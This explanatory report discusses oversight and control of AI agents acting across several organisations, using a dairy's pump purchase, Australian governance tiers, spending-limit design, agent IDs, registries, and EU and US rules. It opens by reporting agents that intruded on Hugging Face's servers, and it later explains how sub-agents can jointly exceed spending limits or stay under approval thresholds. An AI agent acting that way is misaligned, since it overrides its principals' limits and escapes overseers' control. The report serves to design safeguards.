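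OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack with a broad but incomplete stop. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the company slowed some research while it strengthened security and monitoring. Business Today reports that OpenAI paused some model training in August to add safety measures. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that this pause lasted two weeks for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) aimed at deployment. The company held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August.

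The most direct drawback of the pause was lost training time. It did not stop all of OpenAI's work, since the company released a new model, Astra, in early September. A pause also prevents the company from observing how agents behave under new safeguards, unless it lets some of them run in a restricted setting. Its benefit depends on what the company changes in the meantime, since agents that resume with the same incentives and shared services will probably behave much as before.

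OpenAI could order this pause because it owned the agents and the computers they ran on. Hugging Face could lock the intruding agents out of its servers, but it could not end the runs they came from.

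## Agents that belong to other organisations

When agents from several organisations work on the same job, each organisation can stop only its own agents, and perhaps nobody can inspect the whole chain, let alone halt it.

### One purchase through three firms

Suppose a dairy needs a new pump by Friday. Its purchasing agent buys one from a supplier's sales agent, which books a lorry through a haulier's agent. The last column gives the likely position, though contracts and local law can change it.

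| Step | Who authorised it | Who can see it | Who can halt it | Who answers for a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dairy gives its agent a limit of 1,000 | The dairy | The dairy | The dairy | The dairy |
| The agents agree on a pump for 800 | The dairy and the supplier, each for its own agent | Both see the offers, but not each other's instructions | Either firm, until the deal is binding | Whichever firm breaks the contract |
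| The supplier's agent books a lorry | The supplier and the haulier | The supplier and the haulier | Either of them; the dairy can only ask | The haulier to the supplier, the supplier to the dairy |
| The dairy's agent pays when the pump leaves the warehouse | The dairy | The dairy, the supplier and their banks | The dairy or its bank, until the payment clears | The dairy, unless it can recover the money |

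The order form had a field called "deadline". The dairy's agent used it for the day of delivery, but the supplier's agent read it as the day of dispatch and had the lorry collect the pump on Friday. The pump arrived on Monday, by which time the idle production line had cost the dairy 5,000. In each firm's log, the agent did what its principal wanted. Somebody has to compare the two logs to find the mistake, and neither firm has to show its log to the other unless the contract or a court requires it.

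The agents cannot pay for the loss themselves because, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out, they are not legal entities. The dairy at least knows which company to blame, but victims of a stranger's agent often don't. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), they can observe the harmful interaction but have no direct way to connect it to the agent's operator.

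### The Australian framework

How much an overseer can do about such cases depends on which rules the agents' owners share. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides systems into three tiers on this basis. The researchers, from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, wrote the report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, but it does not commit the government to any policy.

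"Singular governance" means that one organisation governs every agent. "Federated governance" means that several organisations accept common rules, which they negotiate or take from a platform. "Open environments" are those where agents deal with strangers' agents under no common authority, and any shared rules are voluntary. The pump purchase is federated if all three firms trade on a marketplace with binding terms, and open if the dairy's agent simply found the supplier on the web.

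A firm can change tiers without noticing. If it builds a sales agent for human customers and a customer then sends an agent instead, the firm's system now contains an agent that the firm does not control and has never tested.

For each tier, Reid and colleagues ask who can apply each safeguard. One safeguard is authorisation, which means making sure that an agent acts with a mandate from its principal. In one of their examples, a company lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, the company notices that it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller did nothing wrong, and the buyer's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

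The buyer could have prevented this on its own by making its agent check its authority again just before committing. Other safeguards need the seller or the marketplace to take part. Both agents could send their principals a structured summary of the terms before the deal becomes binding. A summary that spelled out "delivered to the dairy by Friday" would also have exposed the misunderstanding about the pump. The marketplace could instead impose a cooling-off period, but the seller would then have to hold stock for a sale that may not happen.

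When agents belong to different organisations, oversight changes more than authorisation does. Each firm can still watch its own agents, but it cannot see a pattern they form with other firms' agents. If several sellers' pricing agents learn to follow one another's price rises, each seller sees its own agent making sensible decisions, and only the marketplace sees all the prices moving together. Reid and colleagues therefore want the shared platform to monitor the whole population and its rules to oblige members to report incidents, instead of asking firms to let one another inspect their agents.

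In an open environment, no platform mediates between the agents to do this, and nobody can order all the agents to stop. Even an operator that could interrupt a spreading failure might hesitate, because it is unclear what legal protection it would have for interrupting business.

The framework is more useful for identifying who can act than for judging how well their actions will work. It draws on published research and conversations with a selection of companies, but it does not test its safeguards in working systems. Some of the systems it discusses hardly exist yet. In mid-2026, the companies consulted rarely connected agents on purpose, even internally. Pactum's agents already negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, but people still negotiate for the suppliers.

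### Delegated authority and shared limits

An agent that hands part of its task to a sub-agent must also give it some authority. The basic rule is that a sub-agent should hold no more permission than its parent. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing the permission at each step, so that a sub-agent comparing pump prices can read catalogues but cannot pay. They also recommend a fresh check at every sensitive action, because language models tend to accept another agent's request as legitimate. Without that check, an agent that isn't allowed to pay can ask one that is to make the payment. Security engineers call an agent misused this way a "confused deputy".

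This rule limits each sub-agent's authority but not their combined authority. Suppose an agent with a spending limit of 1,000 creates ten sub-agents with limits of 500 each. Each sub-agent passes the check because its limit is half its parent's, but together they can spend 5,000, five times what the principal allowed. If each of them creates ten more with the same limit, those hundred agents can spend 50,000.

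The parent could instead give each sub-agent an allowance of 100. This keeps total spending within 1,000, but a sub-agent that needs a part for 300 cannot buy it, even if the other nine have spent nothing. A shared limit avoids this problem. All the sub-agents draw on one balance of 1,000, and a payment server refuses any purchase that would overdraw it.

The server also has to deal with purchases that happen at the same time. Suppose the group has spent 400, and two sub-agents check the balance at the same moment. Both see 600 left, both spend 500, and the total reaches 1,400. To prevent this, the server must reserve money for one purchase before it answers the next request, and release the money if the deal falls through. At every moment, it enforces

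money spent + money reserved ≤ 1,000

for the parent and all its descendants together.

When the sellers are other firms, an agent has to reserve funds before it agrees to a deal. If the server checks only payments, the sub-agents may already have signed contracts for 5,000 in total. The server can block the payments, but the sellers may still have valid claims against the principal. No seller would notice anything odd, because each sees only one order for 500.

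The same gap affects any permission whose use adds up across sub-agents, including the rate limits described earlier. If a person must approve purchases above 400, ten sub-agents can each spend 399, for a total of 3,990, without anyone's approval. An overseer needs both narrower permissions and caps on the number of sub-agents and their use of resources, which Reid and colleagues list as separate safeguards.

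Stopping the orchestrator does not automatically stop its sub-agents. Reid and colleagues recommend that the orchestrator pass a shutdown order down to every sub-agent, and that each sub-agent have an expiry time in case the order doesn't arrive. But the order can stop only the firm's own agents. If the supplier shuts down its sales agent after the haulier's agent has accepted a booking, the haulier will still send the lorry.

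### Shared machinery

Chan and colleagues argue that training agents to behave well is not enough when different people's agents interact. They also propose "agent infrastructure", which consists of technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents. They compare it to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer in a different way from driving lessons. The table combines their proposals with what Reid and colleagues found about registries and shared records.

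| Part | What it lets an overseer do | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | Find the person or company behind an agent | Technical standards exist, but no widely trusted body issues identities to agents on the open web |
| Agent ID | Recognise one agent in several places and link sub-agents to their parent | Firms can issue IDs, but other firms may not recognise them |
| Registry | Look up an agent and its credentials | Small ones exist, and MIT's Project NANDA is developing a federated one |
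| Certificate | Check claims about an agent's tools, autonomy or handling of data | Some useful claims are still hard or impossible to verify |
| Signed activity records | Put together several firms' accounts of one event | The techniques exist, but the firms must agree to use them |
| Agent channel | Suspend agents' access to a service without shutting out people | Some protocols exist, but agents can also use websites made for people |
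| Incident reports | Learn about failures elsewhere | Public databases mostly contain harm that is already public |
| Rollback | Cancel an action after a mistake | Banks can void some payments, but no system works across platforms |

Identity binding links an agent to its owner. Like a car's number plate, it need not reveal the owner to everyone, as long as somebody with good reason can find out. An agent ID identifies one running copy of an agent, since two copies of the same model may work for different people. Existing login tokens partly do this, but each works with only one service. If one parent agent sent ten sub-agents to shop at ten stores, their tokens would not show that they had the same parent. IDs linked to the parent would show this if the stores compared them.

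A firm signs a record by attaching a cryptographic mark that only it can produce but anyone can verify. If the supplier had signed its agent's record of the pump order, it could not later change the record unnoticed. The signature would prove only that the supplier committed itself to that version, not that the version is true. The record would also be of little help to the dairy unless it showed how the agent interpreted "deadline".

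Agents, as well as people, could report incidents. Chan and colleagues note that a developer may not see what its agent does to others, while the agents that interact with that agent do. For agents that people run on their own computers, such reports may be almost the only source of information. But agents can also write convincing false reports in large numbers, so the body that receives reports needs a way to filter them.

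Rollbacks can give an agent's owner less reason to supervise it, because someone else will reverse its mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest charging owners for this protection as insurers do, for example with a premium or an excess on each claim.

A firm can benefit from adopting some of these parts alone. The dairy can review its own agent's actions whatever anyone else does, but an ID is useful only if the supplier can read it. Progress has been fastest in payments. According to Reid and colleagues, Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026, which lets the shop and the banks recognise purchases an agent makes for a cardholder. They can tell whose card the agent used, but not whether the agent understood what its principal wanted.

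### Controlled markets

Another approach is to control where agents trade. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the possibility that artificial general intelligence will first appear in a group of agents that have complementary skills but are not generally intelligent on their own. The paper calls this the "patchwork AGI hypothesis". To limit the risks from such a group, it proposes that agents trade with one another inside "sandbox economies", digital markets with rules for transactions, records that auditors can check, reputations and oversight.

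The dairy, the supplier and the haulier would then trade in a market whose operator could see all three agents' dealings and suspend any of the agents. In the Australian framework, this is federated governance with a strong platform. An agent could carry Chan and colleagues' IDs and certificates anywhere, whereas a sandbox protects people only from what happens inside it.

How well it does so depends on its permeability, the extent to which events inside and outside it affect each other. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper also led by Tomašev, accepts that a completely sealed market would have little value. The dairy wants a real pump, so an order in the market must eventually lead to a physical delivery. The safeguards must be in place beforehand, because agents can make thousands of decisions before a person can react.

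Marketplaces with binding rules for sellers already exist, and some sellers on them use software to set prices automatically. A market designed to contain the risks of a large population of general-purpose agents is still a proposal. Such a market would depend on a reputation system that resists fake identities and gives enough weight to criticism, and Reid and colleagues found no system in use that does both.

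### The law in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act does not mention agents as a separate category. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act regulates AI systems whatever their design, and that agents meet its definition of an AI system. The duties that apply depend on what the agent does. An agent that ranks job applicants is "high-risk" and carries the heaviest duties. An agent that buys pumps probably isn't high-risk, so the Act's rule on human oversight would not cover the dairy's purchase.

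That rule, Article 14, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, and guard against trusting it too readily. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it in a safe state.

These demands are hard to apply to a chain of agents because the Act attaches them to a system with an identifiable provider and deployer. Suppose an employer's recruitment agent ranks applicants partly on scores from another company's agent, which gets its data from a third company's agent. The employer's reviewer can override the final ranking and stop the employer's agent, but cannot inspect how the other two agents work or stop them from supplying faulty scores to other employers. Each company might meet Article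 14 for its own system even though nobody can oversee the whole chain. A safe state is also hard to define, since stopping one agent may leave another waiting for an answer or acting on incomplete data.

The difficulty is greater because the Act gives separate obligations to the company that makes the underlying model, the one that builds the agent and the one that uses it, which may all be different. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, and the technical standards for human oversight were unfinished. Nannini and colleagues, who are compliance specialists, conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act, but no court has yet settled the question.

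The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already need safety approval. Article 14 is one of these duties, so it does not yet bind anyone.

The United States has chosen voluntary standards. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists the priorities as industry-led standards, open protocols and security research. The initiative plans voluntary guidelines, so Mondaq overstates its effect when it describes the launch as the moment when agent risk becomes a compliance obligation.

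So far, NIST has mainly produced consultations and principles. A February paper on agents' identity and permissions drew more than 600 responses, and in October NIST published ten principles based on those responses in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Under these principles, as summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should be recorded in a log that it cannot alter. NIST concedes that current technology does not fully meet every principle, and it has not yet published its practical guide.

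If all three firms had followed these principles, the dairy could have traced what happened to its order much more easily. But it would still have had no right to see the haulier's records or stop the haulier's agent.

### Who should keep the register

A single registry that everyone had to use would make IDs far more useful. Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a service that issues the certificates browsers use to recognise secure websites, as the nearest model. It spread almost everywhere because it was free and automatic. But a website's certificate only shows who controls an address, and an agent's ID would likewise not show whether its owner is honest.

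The most immediate risk is to privacy. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity can endanger people and discourage whistleblowers, and that attackers could use a leaked log of an agent's activity to decide which agents to target. A trusted intermediary could hold the names and reveal them only under set conditions, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. For a small purchase, the supplier needs to know only that someone is accountable for the agent.

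A registry's operator would also gain power over who can trade, since it could use its ability to revoke dangerous agents' IDs to shut out competitors' agents. Having several registries would give each operator less power, but would make revocation slower and less reliable, because everyone who might accept a cancelled credential has to be told about it. Credentials that expire within hours reduce that problem but are awkward for agents that run for months.

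Certifiers can fail too, and careless ones can attract the companies that most need to look respectable. TRUSTe, later called TrustArc, sold privacy seals to websites but often did not check the sites' policies. Chan and colleagues cite research that found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

These drawbacks are a reason to keep little data in the registry. It could link IDs to principals, while each firm kept its own signed activity records and disclosed the relevant parts in a dispute. A breach would then expose far less, and the registry's operator could not monitor the firms' activities.

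Even a well-run registry will not cover every agent. People can run agents on their own computers, where no company issues an ID, and an undeclared agent can use a website as if it were a person. People can also easily create many identities where nobody checks them. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could connect more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, to only about 17,000 human owners, an average of nearly 90 each.

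A supplier might let each unregistered agent order goods worth up to 50 on credit. One person with 1,000 identities could then take goods worth 50,000, just as the ten sub-agents could exceed their parent's limit. A shared credit limit of 2,000 for all unregistered agents would cap the loss, but the same person could use it all and leave no credit for honest customers with unregistered agents. The supplier could instead ask unregistered agents to pay in advance. This removes the credit risk without requiring anyone's name, but the buyer then has to trust the supplier to deliver.
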